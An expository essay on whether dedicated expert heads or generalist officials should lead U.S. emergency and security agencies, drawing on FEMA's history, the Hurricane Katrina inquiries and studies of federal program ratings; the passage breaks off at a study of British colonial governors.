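# Dedicated expert heads and generalist officials in emergency and security agencies

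## Four features of an agency head: duties, expertise, legal authority and access

Some government agencies exist mainly for events that seldom happen. The best known in the United States is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states with storms and floods all year round but whose reputation depends on how it handles a few catastrophes. A newer one, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), works to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure from attack. Both are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in 2002 out of 22 existing agencies. In a catastrophe, either the agency head or the DHS secretary could plausibly take charge. The agency head has no other job, while the secretary outranks the agency head and is also responsible for borders, airports and the Coast Guard. Proposals to give DHS emergency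 powers over AI systems have again raised the question of which official should decide.

Arguments for the agency head usually rely on the idea of a "dedicated expert", which combines at least four features: having only one job, knowing the subject, holding legal authority, and having access to the President. An official can have any one of these without the others, so a reform that provides one won't necessarily provide the rest.

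One can also reasonably doubt how much the arrangement of offices matters. In *How to Do It?*, the reorganization chapter of its 2004 report on the September 11 attacks, the 9/11 Commission conceded that the quality of the people matters more than the structure of the organization. But it added, "Good people can overcome bad structures. They should not have to," and recommended a reorganization.

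### How a department works

A cabinet department is led by a secretary and contains agencies, or components. The President nominates the secretary and many of the component heads, subject to Senate confirmation. Within DHS, the heads of FEMA, CISA, Customs and Border Protection, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement all need Senate confirmation under *Title 6* of the U.S. Code. The President alone appoints the director of the Secret Service.

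The same title contains a provision that probably matters more than the appointment rules. It vests all functions of the department's officers, employees and units in the secretary, who may delegate them to anyone in the department unless the law provides otherwise. By default, then, a component head exercises authority delegated by the secretary. Congress can make exceptions, and in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, it passed the Post-Katrina Act, which changed FEMA's position. Since then, according to FEMA's training page *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act*, the agency has been a distinct entity within DHS and its head has reported directly to the secretary.

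The secretary's own job is very large. DHS has roughly 272,000 civilian and military staff, making it the third largest federal agency, and it requested $118.39 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). In *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the secretary and deputy secretary, Mullin and Edgar (2026), described the department's work to a House committee, giving each component about a paragraph. They covered border security, 41,500 immigration detention beds, airport screening, the Coast Guard's fleet, protection of the nation's leaders, cybersecurity, disaster relief, research laboratories, police training and the processing of immigration benefits.

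Budget share is a crude measure of how much of a secretary's attention the two emergency agencies get. According to the Congressional Research Service, CISA accounts for $2.49 billion, or about 2.5 percent, of a gross discretionary request of $99.39 billion. FEMA accounts for $32.76 billion, but $28.38 billion of that is the Disaster Relief Fund's allotment for major disasters, which leaves $4.38 billion for everything else the agency does. On an ordinary day, neither agency is likely to be a secretary's top priority.

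A component can also suffer from political disputes unrelated to its work. Congress deadlocked over immigration enforcement in early 2026, and DHS went without funding from February 14 to April 30, a record. Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that the department lost about 8 percent of its workforce over the shutdowns (GovCIO Media, *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*, 2026). CISA, which does not enforce immigration law, lost about a third of its employees, though dismissals probably account for part of that.

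Because Senate confirmation is slow and officials leave without warning, a post may be held by an acting official, who performs its duties without having been confirmed to it. A 1998 law, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, governs most such cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) explains that the departed official's first assistant takes over automatically unless the President chooses a senior official of the same agency or anyone the Senate has confirmed to another post. The President can therefore put a confirmed official from an unrelated field in charge of a specialist agency. If there is no nominee, the acting official may generally serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy, according to *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* from the GAO, Congress's audit office. A nomination extends this period.

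Some duties belong by statute or regulation to the officeholder alone. If an unauthorized person performs one of them, the act has no legal force, and the agency can't ratify it afterwards. When nobody is lawfully acting in a post below the top of a department, only the department's head may perform these duties. The duties of a vacant expert post can therefore pass to a generalist. The effect is limited in practice because some courts let an agency delegate any duty that the law doesn't reserve to the officeholder, and most duties may be of that kind.

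Vacancies are common enough to matter in emergencies. FEMA's *Former Administrators*, a list that runs from 1979 to 2016, contains nine regular heads and ten spells under acting ones. Acting heads ran the agency from June 1989 to August 1990, a stretch that took in both Hurricane Hugo and the Loma Prieta earthquake in California. The political scientist Karen Hult counts both among FEMA's poor responses; Hult, in *Staffing Up* (2008), was reviewing a book by David Lewis on presidential appointments. The overlap doesn't show that the vacancy caused the failures. (Hurricane Andrew, another of the poor responses, came in 1992 under a regular director.)

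The Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as FEMA's head in August 2026, according to Aoun Angueira's *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA and clears more than 70 other Trump nominees* (2026). CISA, by contrast, had gone nearly two years without a confirmed director when a nominee, an executive at the software company Palantir, came before a Senate committee that November. The hearing lasted less than an hour, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee 'disqualified' after nomination hearing* (2026), and senators spent little of it on how he would run the agency.

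### Pulling the features apart

The four features need separate definitions.

- Undivided duty: the official leads one function or agency and has no other job. Dual-hatting, which means giving one person two posts at the same time, takes this away. So does a single post with many functions, such as a secretary's.
- Expertise: the official has professional experience in the function the agency performs. A generalist lacks it and owes the post to broad political or managerial ability.
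- Statutory authority: an act of Congress gives the power to the office. Power on loan from a superior, who can take it back, doesn't count, however large it is.
- Access: the official can put advice to the President directly, without sending it through somebody else. Congress can name an office as the President's principal adviser on a subject, but that is a title, and a President may still prefer to listen to other people.

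Duties and expertise are the easiest to check from the outside, and real officials have filled all four combinations.

| | Expert in the function | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| One job | James Lee Witt, FEMA director, 1993–2001: had run Arkansas's emergency office for four years | Ron Klain, White House Ebola response coordinator, 2014: had been chief of staff to two vice presidents |
| Many jobs | Robert Gates, Director of Central Intelligence, 1991–1993: a career intelligence officer with three roles in one post | Michael Chertoff, Secretary of Homeland Security, 2005–2009: a former federal judge and prosecutor |

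Witt and Gates were both experts in their agencies' work. Witt was the first FEMA head to arrive with extensive experience of disaster response, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *James Witt*. Gates spent nearly 27 years in intelligence and is the only career officer to have risen from an entry-level job at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to director, according to the Department of Defense's *Robert M. Gates*. His many duties came with the post, since a 1992 law recognized the director as head of the CIA, head of the US intelligence community, and the President's principal adviser on intelligence, according to a government study from the GPO (the federal printing office).

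The White House deliberately picked a generalist, Klain. Its press secretary told reporters, in remarks aired on PBS, that the administration had wanted "not an Ebola expert, but rather an implementation expert."

Chertoff is harder to classify. He helped trace the September 11 attacks to al-Qaida as head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, according to the White House's official biography, *Michael Chertoff*. He could fairly be called an expert on terrorism cases, but he was a generalist on hurricanes. No secretary, however well chosen, will be an expert in more than a small part of a department whose work ranges from passport checks to flood relief.

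Legal authority and access can't be inferred from the table. As secretary, Chertoff held every function of the department by statute. By 2004 the Director of Central Intelligence was briefing the President in person, but he had little authority outside the CIA. The 9/11 Commission found that he lacked three powers any chief executive needs over the 15 agencies in his charge: control of the money, the ability to hire and fire senior managers, and the ability to set common standards for staff and information systems. Klain had one job and, at least on paper, no direct line to the President. A White House official said he would report to the homeland security adviser and the national security adviser, according to Illinois Public Media's *White House Appoints An Ebola 'Czar'*.

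FEMA's own history comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the director's access to the President changed while the office stayed the same. In 1996 the directorship rose to Cabinet level. Witt had already held the job for three years, with the same background and no second post, so the main change was in his standing with the President. The reverse happened in 2003, when DHS absorbed FEMA and, according to Hult, the director, Joe Allbaugh, resigned, having lost his direct link to the White House. But other DHS components also took over many of the people and much of the money that FEMA had devoted to preparedness, and the law now assigned FEMA's functions to the DHS secretary. These changes make it harder to attribute what followed to the loss of access.

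Courts have usually held that a lawful acting officer has the same legal powers as a confirmed one. But the Center for Presidential Transition's *Updating the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reports that acting officials often lack the perceived authority that comes with confirmation, and that many have to do several jobs at once. An experienced deputy who becomes acting head may therefore have the expertise and legal authority, but less time for the job and less influence than a confirmed head.

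### What "performs better" could mean

Suppose somebody claims that expert heads perform better than generalists. Better at what?

One possible measure of an agency's performance is speed, meaning how many hours pass before it makes a decision or before help arrives. People ultimately care about lives and property lost, but those losses depend at least as much on the strength of the storm and the work of state and local officials as on anyone in Washington. Program ratings are more systematic. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office scored federal programs from 0 to 100 on their management and results, and the government's personnel office surveyed federal employees on topics that included their leaders. The quality of advice may matter most in an emergency nobody has seen before, but it is the hardest to observe because advice is usually private and a President can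 ignore good advice or get lucky with bad advice.

An agency or its head can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A head may decide quickly but wrongly. An agency may file excellent plans and earn a high rating, then fail in the first week of a real disaster.

The big advantage of ratings is that there are many of them, while catastrophes are few. In President Clinton's eight years, FEMA dealt with 348 presidentially declared disasters in more than 6,500 counties, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *James Lee Witt*, but the very large ones were only the costliest flood in the nation's history up to that time, the costliest earthquake, and a dozen serious hurricanes. The other 300-odd provide a good deal of evidence about how the agency handled routine work, but whether skill at routine work carries over to a catastrophe is disputed.

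Suppose generalist heads mishandle 40 percent of catastrophes and expert heads only 20 percent. Detecting even this huge difference with a conventional statistical test (5 percent significance, 80 percent power) would require about 80 catastrophes under each kind of head. If the country has a few catastrophes a decade, observing that many would take centuries. The calculation also ignores the fact that some catastrophes are harder to handle than others.

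Prevention is even harder to assess, because success leaves no event to count. *Michael Chertoff*, a biography from the House Intelligence Committee, says his greatest successes earned few headlines "because the important news is what didn't happen." That may well be true, but a biographer could write the same about a secretary who had prevented nothing. The biography also credits Chertoff with turning FEMA into an effective organization after Katrina. However, FEMA got a new head in September 2005 and a new governing statute in 2006, so any improvement has at least three possible explanations.

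Presidents don't appoint agency heads at random, so a problem would remain even with a larger sample. A President who cares about an agency may appoint an expert, listen to that expert and protect the agency's budget, all at once. Witt had only one job and a background in emergencies, but he was also, as Hult points out, a friend of Clinton's from Arkansas. Michael Brown, who led FEMA when Katrina struck, also had only one job, but he lacked Witt's background in emergencies and, because FEMA was by then part of a larger department, Witt's place in the Cabinet. If FEMA did well under Witt and badly under Brown, expertise and access are both possible reasons, and comparing the two men can't separate them without a closer look at what each was able to do.

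## FEMA's leaders from Hurricane Andrew to Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992 and did $43.7 billion of damage in 2005 dollars, a record until Katrina. Officials at first assumed that the storm had missed the heavily populated areas, which delayed the response. In a review written for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration called FEMA "a patient in triage" and told the President and Congress to decide whether to treat it or let it die. James Lee Witt took over the agency soon afterward, in 1993.

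The academy criticized the "uneven quality of its political executives" and recommended limiting the number of presidential appointees and promoting the most qualified FEMA employees. But it also blamed neglect by Congress and the White House, a fragmented legal charter and irregular funding, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's 2006 report on Katrina. New executives would have solved only the first of these problems.

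Hurricane Iniki also suggests that leadership alone doesn't explain how well FEMA performed. Iniki wrecked much of the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992, a few weeks after Andrew, when the same people were running FEMA. The agency sent supplies there before local officials had asked for any. GAO judged this response more effective than the one in Florida, according to *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House select committee.

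### What Witt changed

Witt and his colleagues organized FEMA around preparedness, response, recovery, and mitigation (reducing the damage from future disasters), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* (2007). He filled senior posts with people experienced in emergency management. The agency also improved its recovery and mitigation programs and its staff training.

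The Senate committee cites three studies as evidence that results improved. In March 1994 the academy reviewed FEMA again and called Witt's appointment the greatest plus for the agency. In 2000 Jerry Ellig of George Mason University's Mercatus Center found "major improvement in both performance and cost-effectiveness." The same year R. Steven Daniels and Carolyn Clark-Daniels credited the experienced senior officials with improvements but noted that the agency still had problems.

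This is decent evidence that FEMA became better managed. It is weaker evidence that FEMA got better at handling catastrophes, because the passages the committee quotes don't compare how quickly help arrived in similar storms. At least one serious weakness remained after Witt left. FEMA staffs large disasters mostly with part-time reservists, and 12 studies between 1992 and 2005 found problems with that system. Several of FEMA's field coordinators told the committee that the agency could handle small and medium disasters but wasn't organized for very large ones. Perhaps Witt made FEMA good at the disasters it usually faced, but neither he nor anyone else prepared it for the largest ones.

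### Allbaugh, Brown and the move into DHS

Joe Allbaugh, who succeeded Witt in 2001, wanted a smaller federal role. He told Congress that disaster aid might have become "an oversized entitlement program" and that states and localities should again take the lead. In March 2001, a national security commission proposed a new homeland security agency with FEMA as its "necessary core." Congress created DHS in 2002 and put FEMA inside it, but the department's leaders soon began moving work out of FEMA.

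The 2002 law gave terrorism preparedness to another part of DHS. In January 2004 Secretary Tom Ridge took away the grants that FEMA had used to help states plan and train, over the objections of Michael Brown, by then FEMA's head. In July 2005 Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced that FEMA would lose its remaining preparedness work. This change took effect on October 1, a month after Katrina, though people often cite it as a cause of the failed response to the storm. The loss of the grants is a more likely cause. Bruce Baughman, who ran Alabama's emergency agency, testified that without the grants states saw FEMA's staff only when a disaster struck.

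Officials disagreed about how much money FEMA lost to DHS. Brown testified that DHS had diverted $77.9 million over three fiscal years. The department's chief financial officer conceded $25 million, and its deputy secretary said the charges paid for shared services, such as copier maintenance, at a lower unit cost. The budget requests that DHS refused probably mattered more. It turned down $100 million for catastrophic planning in fiscal year 2004 and another $100 million the next year for a disaster housing plan and better response teams. The national response teams, which had 125 to 175 members each after the September 11 attacks, were down to about 25. In June 2004 the field coordinators warned Brown in a memo that the teams had no money for training or equipment. Brown didn't reply, and later said he couldn't get the funds.

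Brown joined FEMA as its general counsel in February 2001, after about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association. Early in his career he had worked for the city of Edmond, Oklahoma, where he helped develop an emergency operations center. The White House promoted him to head of FEMA in 2003 without sending the Senate a new nomination, and the committee disputed whether this was proper. By August 2005 he was no longer a complete novice, since he had been at the agency for four and a half years and had led it through the four hurricanes that hit Florida in 2004.

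Brown's front office also lacked experience. Only one person who worked there under him had managed emergencies before joining FEMA. In January 2005 the consulting firm MITRE interviewed 11 of the agency's senior executives, including Brown, and heard repeated complaints about unqualified political appointees. Officials at the level below had much more experience. Michael Lowder, the deputy director of response, had over 31 years' experience as a first responder or emergency manager, and his acting chief, Edward Buikema, had spent 15 years in the emergency-management division of Michigan's state police.

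### August 27 to September 2, 2005

Officials had rehearsed this disaster in a 2004 exercise called Hurricane Pam, which estimated that a major hurricane could put most of New Orleans under water and kill 60,000 people. DHS also had a new National Response Plan, which left it to the department's secretary to convene senior officials from across the government to think several days ahead, and to name a principal federal official to coordinate the response on the ground. It was also up to him to invoke the plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex, under which federal agencies send help without waiting for states to request it.

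On Saturday, August 27, FEMA's briefing slides showed the storm heading directly for New Orleans and warned that its effects could exceed Pam's estimates. Lowder wrote to colleagues that if this was the New Orleans scenario, "we are already way behind." Buikema was away because Brown had let him leave the day before for a conference in Alaska. Brown told a noon video conference that his gut hurt about this storm, and Joe Hagin, the White House deputy chief of staff, listened and asked no questions. Chertoff was at home working on unrelated matters and appears to have done nothing about Katrina except receive a briefing on the video conference, according to *Federal Preparations*, another chapter of the Senate report. That evening President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana, which presidents rarely do before a hurricane lands. The last to do so had been Clinton in 1999.

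On Sunday Bush and Chertoff joined the noon conference. Max Mayfield, director of the National Hurricane Center, said water might come over the levees and called this a "very, very grave concern." Chertoff asked whether Brown needed anything from the Coast Guard or the military, and Brown assured him that both were engaged. Officials from Louisiana and Mississippi said they were satisfied with federal help. Bush promised assistance but asked no questions. He had also telephoned Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, to urge a mandatory evacuation. According to the House Select Committee, officials had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall, but the order for New Orleans came only 19 hours before landfall. Brown flew to the Gulf that afternoon.

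The storm made landfall on Monday morning. At about 7:30 the city's disaster chief telephoned officials in Washington to say that water had breached the levee system, according to Facing South's *Katrina* (2006). By 11:13 a.m. Eastern time the White House's homeland security staff were circulating a report of a broken levee, according to *Government Response*, the Senate report's chapter on the White House. Bush kept to his schedule of Medicare events in Arizona and California. That evening Marty Bahamonde, the only FEMA official in New Orleans, flew over the city in a Coast Guard helicopter, saw that about 80 percent of it was under water, and telephoned Brown. Brown said he would call the White House, but Chertoff went to bed believing the levees had held.

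Bahamonde's report reached the White House in writing just after midnight, but officials there didn't treat the breach as confirmed until about 6:30 on Tuesday morning. Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, later said that earlier confirmation would have changed nothing, because nobody could repair a levee overnight and rescuers were already at work. The House committee disagreed, and its argument seems better. Unlike water spilling over a levee, water coming through a breach keeps rising after the storm surge falls, so the people left in the city would need to get out. The first federal decision to order buses came on Tuesday, when a FEMA official at the Superdome, the stadium used as a shelter, saw the flood approaching.

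Chertoff convened the senior interagency group at 11:30 that morning. Late in the day, about 36 hours after landfall, he signed a memo declaring Katrina an Incident of National Significance and naming Brown the principal federal official. Brown says he told Bush, Vice President Cheney and Chertoff by telephone that afternoon that this was "the big one" and that he needed the military and the whole Cabinet.

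The House committee found that Chertoff should have declared Katrina an Incident of National Significance by Saturday. *Failures in National Response Plan*, a chapter of the Senate report, says Katrina had been one since Saturday evening, because under the plan any presidential emergency declaration automatically gave an event that status. Chertoff himself testified that the memo making the declaration was unnecessary. The Senate version is more accurate, and it makes the delay in declaring less important than the delay in using the secretary's other powers. Chertoff never invoked the plan's catastrophic annex, which DHS argued was meant for disasters with little or no notice.

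On Wednesday, August 31, Bush returned to Washington and put Chertoff in charge of a Cabinet-level task force, which demanded a list of resources from each agency. The deputy secretary later said that on Thursday the department's leaders "tried to kick it up a notch." Large numbers of buses reached New Orleans that day. FEMA also asked the Pentagon to take over the delivery of supplies, and a colonel replied that the request had to go to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Rumsfeld backed it on Friday, September 2, and the orders followed on Saturday. On Friday, Bush was still saying that the levees had broken on Tuesday.

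More than 1,500 people died, according to the executive summary of the Senate report, *Hurricane Katrina*. Brown resigned on September 12.

### What the inquiries concluded about leadership

The Senate committee blamed both men. Its *Overview* concludes that Brown lacked the leadership skills his job required, failed to position enough people and equipment before the storm, and deliberately failed to communicate with Chertoff, his superior. It also says that Chertoff "made only top-level inquiries" and accepted the reassurances he got. The House committee focused more on Chertoff and found that he had used his powers under the plan "late, ineffectively, or not at all." It also doubted that the President had received adequate professional advice.

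GAO concluded that the government had not designated anyone in advance to lead the response, according to VPM's *Clear and Decisive Leadership* (2006). It repeated a 1993 recommendation that one person, directly accountable to the President, should lead and coordinate the federal effort in a catastrophe. The recommendation calls for clear responsibility and access to the President, but doesn't settle whether that person should be an expert.

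The White House's review was less critical. Its chapter *Transforming National Preparedness* called for strengthening national preparedness and response. The Senate committee noted that the review portrayed Bush as actively engaged before landfall but gave no details of his briefings or conversations. Both committees complained that the White House had withheld information. Much of what is known about Brown's warnings to the President therefore comes from Brown, who gave his account after losing his job and had reason to defend himself.

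### Which features failed

Two explanations are partly right but cover only some of the failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina. The popular one is that an unqualified man ran FEMA, and the other is that his superior was too busy.

| Failure | Feature it bears on |
|---|---|
| DHS refused FEMA's requests for planning money | Access and statutory authority: Brown could neither fund the work himself nor get the decision reversed |
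| FEMA mobilized too few people and too little equipment before landfall | Expertise, and money |
| Chertoff did little over the weekend and accepted reassurances | Undivided duty and expertise |
| Brown went around Chertoff to the White House | Access, used in a way that cut out the official with the legal authority |
| The principal federal official couldn't command anyone | Statutory authority |
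| Brown remained FEMA's head after taking that post | Undivided duty |
| Levees collapsed, and the city and state had no working evacuation plan | None of the four |

The problems in the last row probably caused a large share of the harm. Two of New Orleans's drainage canals failed at their foundations, and no government agency had a plan for responding to a breach. The city had promised to help residents without transport but had made no arrangements. The state transportation department had agreed to move people in an emergency and had done nothing to prepare. Two days after landfall, Louisiana was bringing in consultants to teach its emergency staff the basic command system they should already have known under the national plan. No FEMA director could have fixed all this in a weekend, though one with money and good relations with the state might have started years earlier.

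The effect of Brown's lack of expertise is harder to assess than his résumé suggests, because he did recognize the danger. He was calling Katrina a potential catastrophe by the weekend, before the President or the secretary showed much urgency, but he didn't turn that warning into a much larger operation. Experienced people struggled with this too. Scott Wells, a FEMA coordinator, told Buikema before landfall, "I don't think we're thinking big enough." The state officials who sounded satisfied on Sunday were the kind of professionals a generalist is supposed to trust. Chertoff later said that the emergency managers on that call had hundreds of years of experience between them. He testified that he was not a hurricane expert, and he didn't ask about buses or the supply system, which had performed badly in Florida the year before. An expert secretary might have known to ask about them.

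The clearest sign that the secretary's many duties crowded out Katrina comes from Saturday. But even after joining Sunday's conference, he used none of his special powers. He had been secretary for less than seven months, and the Senate committee thought that neither he nor his staff fully understood the department's role under the new plan. More free time might not have helped much if he didn't know what the job required, and Brown failed even though he had only one job until Tuesday.

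The plan barred the principal federal official from holding any other post, and the Senate committee criticized Brown's double role because another disaster might need FEMA's director. An earthquake did strike California on September 1, but it was minor, so the problem remained hypothetical. Brown's lack of legal authority caused more trouble. Chertoff called him his "battlefield commander," but federal disaster law gives the power to direct agencies and commit money to a different official, the federal coordinating officer in each state. After Coast Guard Vice Admiral Thad Allen replaced Brown, the government eventually made him the coordinating officer for all three Gulf states as well. This also broke with the plan, but both of Allen's posts concerned the same disaster, and the coordinating post gave him the legal authority he needed to direct the response.

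Brown testified that he spoke to White House officials at least 30 times over the weekend before landfall. If his account is accurate, he had plenty of access, but it didn't produce an early mobilization, and it left Chertoff, who had the power to order one, less well informed. A secretary's rank could have helped in dealing with the Pentagon. David Walker, who headed GAO, told the Senate committee that however capable the leader of a response is, "level matters in this town." Chertoff could have called Rumsfeld days before FEMA's request reached a colonel. The ability to make such a call is the best argument for giving a Cabinet official the lead, but it helps only if the official uses it.

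It is hard to blame DHS alone for FEMA's poor response to Katrina, because the Coast Guard was in the same department, answered to the same secretary, and rescued more than 33,000 people. The Coast Guard had well-rehearsed hurricane plans and didn't wait for requests for help.

Mississippi is a closer comparison because FEMA's own staff ran the federal response there, also under Brown and Chertoff. William Carwile, the coordinating officer and a veteran, had worked closely with Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, during the 2004 hurricanes. When Fugate wrote that he was shipping water and ice without a formal request, Carwile told him to continue and promised to sort out the paperwork later. The House committee took this as evidence for putting experienced professionals in charge and letting them commit resources without approval from above. But Carwile had legal authority and a friend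 with supplies as well as expertise, and he didn't have to evacuate a flooded city below sea level, so his success can't show how he would have done in New Orleans.

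## Whether expert heads run programs better

Two FEMA directors are too few to show whether expertise matters. Within days of Michael Brown's resignation, Princeton political scientist David Lewis released a study of 245 agency heads, which might be enough. Programs under political appointees had scored lower on the White House's own ratings than programs under career civil servants, according to Government Executive's *Agencies run by career execs get better management grades*. The papers that Lewis and two coauthors published on these ratings are probably still the best systematic evidence on American agency heads.

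### How the White House rated programs

The ratings came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, applied to nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. For each program, an OMB examiner and the agency answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions, and OMB's senior staff settled any disagreement. The answers produced a score from 0 to 100 for each of four sections: results (50 percent of the total score), purpose and design (20 percent), management (20 percent) and strategic planning (10 percent). OMB also gave each program one of five grades: ineffective, results not demonstrated, adequate, moderately effective or effective.

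*Political Appointees and the Competence of Federal Program Management* (Gilmour and Lewis 2006) reprints the main questions, which include whether the program's purpose is clear, whether managers are held accountable for costs and results, whether the program meets its annual goals, and whether independent evaluators consider it effective. None of the questions is about emergencies. The purpose section was also too easy to distinguish programs well, since nearly half of the first programs rated got a perfect 100 on it.

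### Career chiefs and political appointees

Gilmour and Lewis used the first 234 programs to compare bureaus (agencies inside a department, like FEMA) run by Senate-confirmed heads with bureaus run by members of the Senior Executive Service. The Service is a corps of 7,000 to 8,000 managers who rank just below the confirmed appointees. They controlled for the department, the program's type and age, and the politics of the year it began. Programs under Senate-confirmed heads scored about 10 points lower overall. They did worse on planning, management and results, but not on purpose and design.

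The Senior Executive Service contains both career officials and political appointees, and in this sample the two groups scored about the same. This counts against the view that a career background is what matters. But the career officials ran only 20 of these programs and the political appointees ran 29, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, expanded the sample to 614 programs and collected the biographies of their 245 bureau chiefs. About a quarter of the chiefs were career officials. Their programs averaged 69.6 points, against 63.5 for those run by Senate-confirmed appointees. About 70 percent of this difference came from the results section and less than a tenth from purpose and planning, so better mission statements don't explain all of it.

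The two groups' programs differed, however. Programs run by confirmed appointees had an average budget of $2.2 billion, and those run by career chiefs $411 million. Lewis controlled for budget, type of program, the number of programs OMB had rated in the bureau, whether the chief served a fixed term or chaired a commission, and whether the program dated from a Democratic presidency or a period of divided government. The gap was still 5 to 6 points, which is about a third of a standard deviation, or enough to move a program from the 5th percentile to the 10th.

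To explain the gap, Lewis replaced the label "appointee" with facts from each chief's biography and found two that predicted scores. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before taking charge of it scored about 5 points higher. Each extra ten months in the post added 2 to 2.5 points, though the benefit ran out after seven to ten years. Among career chiefs, 71 percent had worked in the bureau before, compared with 25 percent of confirmed appointees. Career chiefs had also been in charge for longer, an average of 38 months compared with 20.

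Graduate degrees and private-sector management experience, which appointees were more likely to have, did not predict program scores. Nor did management experience elsewhere in government, which suggests that a good manager who moves to another agency can't count on the same results. The largest effect came from fixed terms. Programs whose chiefs had them scored 11 to 12 points higher, about twice the gap between career chiefs and appointees, although few chiefs had such terms.

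Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, analyzed all 1,016 programs that OMB rated. They confirmed the general gap and then compared appointees who had worked for President Bush's campaign or the national party with other appointees. Programs under the campaign and party appointees scored 9 to 13 points lower.

| Study | Programs in the data | Groups compared | Difference in PART score |
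|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmour and Lewis | 234 | Senate-confirmed heads and senior executives | About 10 points lower for confirmed heads |
| Lewis | 614 | Political appointees and career chiefs | 5 to 6 points lower for appointees |
| Gallo and Lewis | 1,016 | Political appointees and career chiefs | 5 to 7 points lower for appointees |
| Gallo and Lewis | 1,016 | Campaign or party appointees and other appointees | 9 to 13 points lower for campaign or party appointees |

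The last row is the most striking and the least secure, because only 16 managers had worked for the campaign or the party. When Gallo and Lewis controlled for the department, the penalty fell to between 4 and 6 points and was no longer significant by the usual standard. They also tried a broader definition that included anyone newspapers had linked to the campaign. With that definition, they found a penalty of about 8 points, but only when they excluded programs whose listed head was a cabinet secretary.

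### From a gap in scores to a case for experts

A gap in PART scores doesn't by itself tell a President whom to put in charge of an emergency agency. That takes an argument with at least five premises:

1. PART scores track how well programs perform.
2. Errors in the scores don't favor career chiefs.
3. Career chiefs and appointees had equally difficult programs to run.
4. Career chiefs scored higher because they were experts.
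5. Heads who do well at routine work also do well in a catastrophe.

In a survey of career executives who had taken part in the ratings, only about 18 percent said that PART generally or almost always picked up real differences among their agency's programs, and twice as many said that it rarely or never did. Gallo and Lewis therefore repeated their analysis on the agencies where most respondents thought the scores reflected real differences at least sometimes, and both gaps remained. This is somewhat reassuring, though an agency could be included even if most of its respondents thought the scores reflected real differences only sometimes.

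A more specific weakness appears in Lewis's *Web Appendix for “Testing Pendleton's Premise”*, which replaces the 0 to 100 score with OMB's five grades. The estimated effect of having an appointee in charge was −0.14 on the statistical model's scale, with a standard error of 0.16, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lewis replies that the grades carry less information than the scores and are easier to manipulate politically. The point about information is fair, since a program can gain six points without changing grade. But a large difference in performance should probably have shown up in the grades too. Gilmour and Lewis did find lower grades for confirmed heads in the first 234 programs, and Gallo and Lewis found lower grades for appointees in the agencies with the more trusted scores. Overall, the null result suggests that the effect is small but gives little reason to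 think there is none.

The ratings also came from OMB, a White House office with a political interest in them. Lewis argues persuasively that OMB would, if anything, have favored the President's own appointees, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one. He also checked whether appointees had been deliberately weakening programs that Republicans disliked. If so, excluding programs created when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency from the analysis should have narrowed the gap, but it widened.

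Skill at paperwork is harder to rule out as a source of error. Agencies earned points by documenting goals and measuring progress, and Gallo and Lewis acknowledge evidence that some programs scored higher because their executives were better at the PART process. A chief who has spent years in a bureau presumably knows which figures to report. Some of the advantage of career executives could reflect this skill, which the controls don't fully account for.

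Appointees may also get the hardest or most contentious programs, which would lower the programs' scores even if appointees were equally good managers. Lewis checked for this bias using circumstances that affect who runs a program but shouldn't affect its score, such as whether the program began in wartime, and found no sign of it. Such tests can easily miss a bias, though, and suitable circumstances are hard to find. A more basic problem is that OMB rated each program only once, so nobody can compare the same program's scores under an appointee and under a career chief.

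The premise about expertise is the weakest. Career status describes how people got their jobs, and Lewis's measure of experience records only whether they had worked in the same bureau before. By that measure, Brown counts as experienced because he had already worked at FEMA, while Witt does not. When Lewis controlled for the department, the effect of bureau experience fell to 3.5 points and was only marginally significant, and the effect of tenure was no longer significant. In their larger sample, Gallo and Lewis found no effect of bureau experience and a tenure effect of 0.6 to 0.7 points a year, about a quarter of Lewis's estimate.

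So the gap between career chiefs and appointees is fairly robust, but the claim that it exists because career chiefs know more is not. Gallo and Lewis suggest another explanation, that talented career officials have less reason to stay or to invest in their skills if outsiders keep getting the top jobs. Many experienced professionals left FEMA, for example, in the two years after a former campaign manager took it over. Such losses could harm an agency even if the outsider was competent.

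PART provides no evidence on whether routine skill carries over to a catastrophe, and almost none on divided attention, because nearly all of these bureau chiefs had only one job. Gallo and Lewis did list a cabinet secretary as the head of roughly 220 programs, often because OMB's worksheet named no bureau, but they doubted that a secretary had run these programs from day to day. When they excluded these programs as a check, the gap between appointees and career chiefs shrank by one or two points. That change doesn't measure how much having many duties hurts performance, because the officials who actually ran the programs aren't in the data.

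### Patronage and selection

Stronger causal evidence comes from cases where something other than the leader's own record changed who was in charge or how much favor they enjoyed. Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, studied the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. When a new minister took office in London, some governors lost a personal connection to their superior and others gained one, so Xu could compare the same governor with and without a connection.

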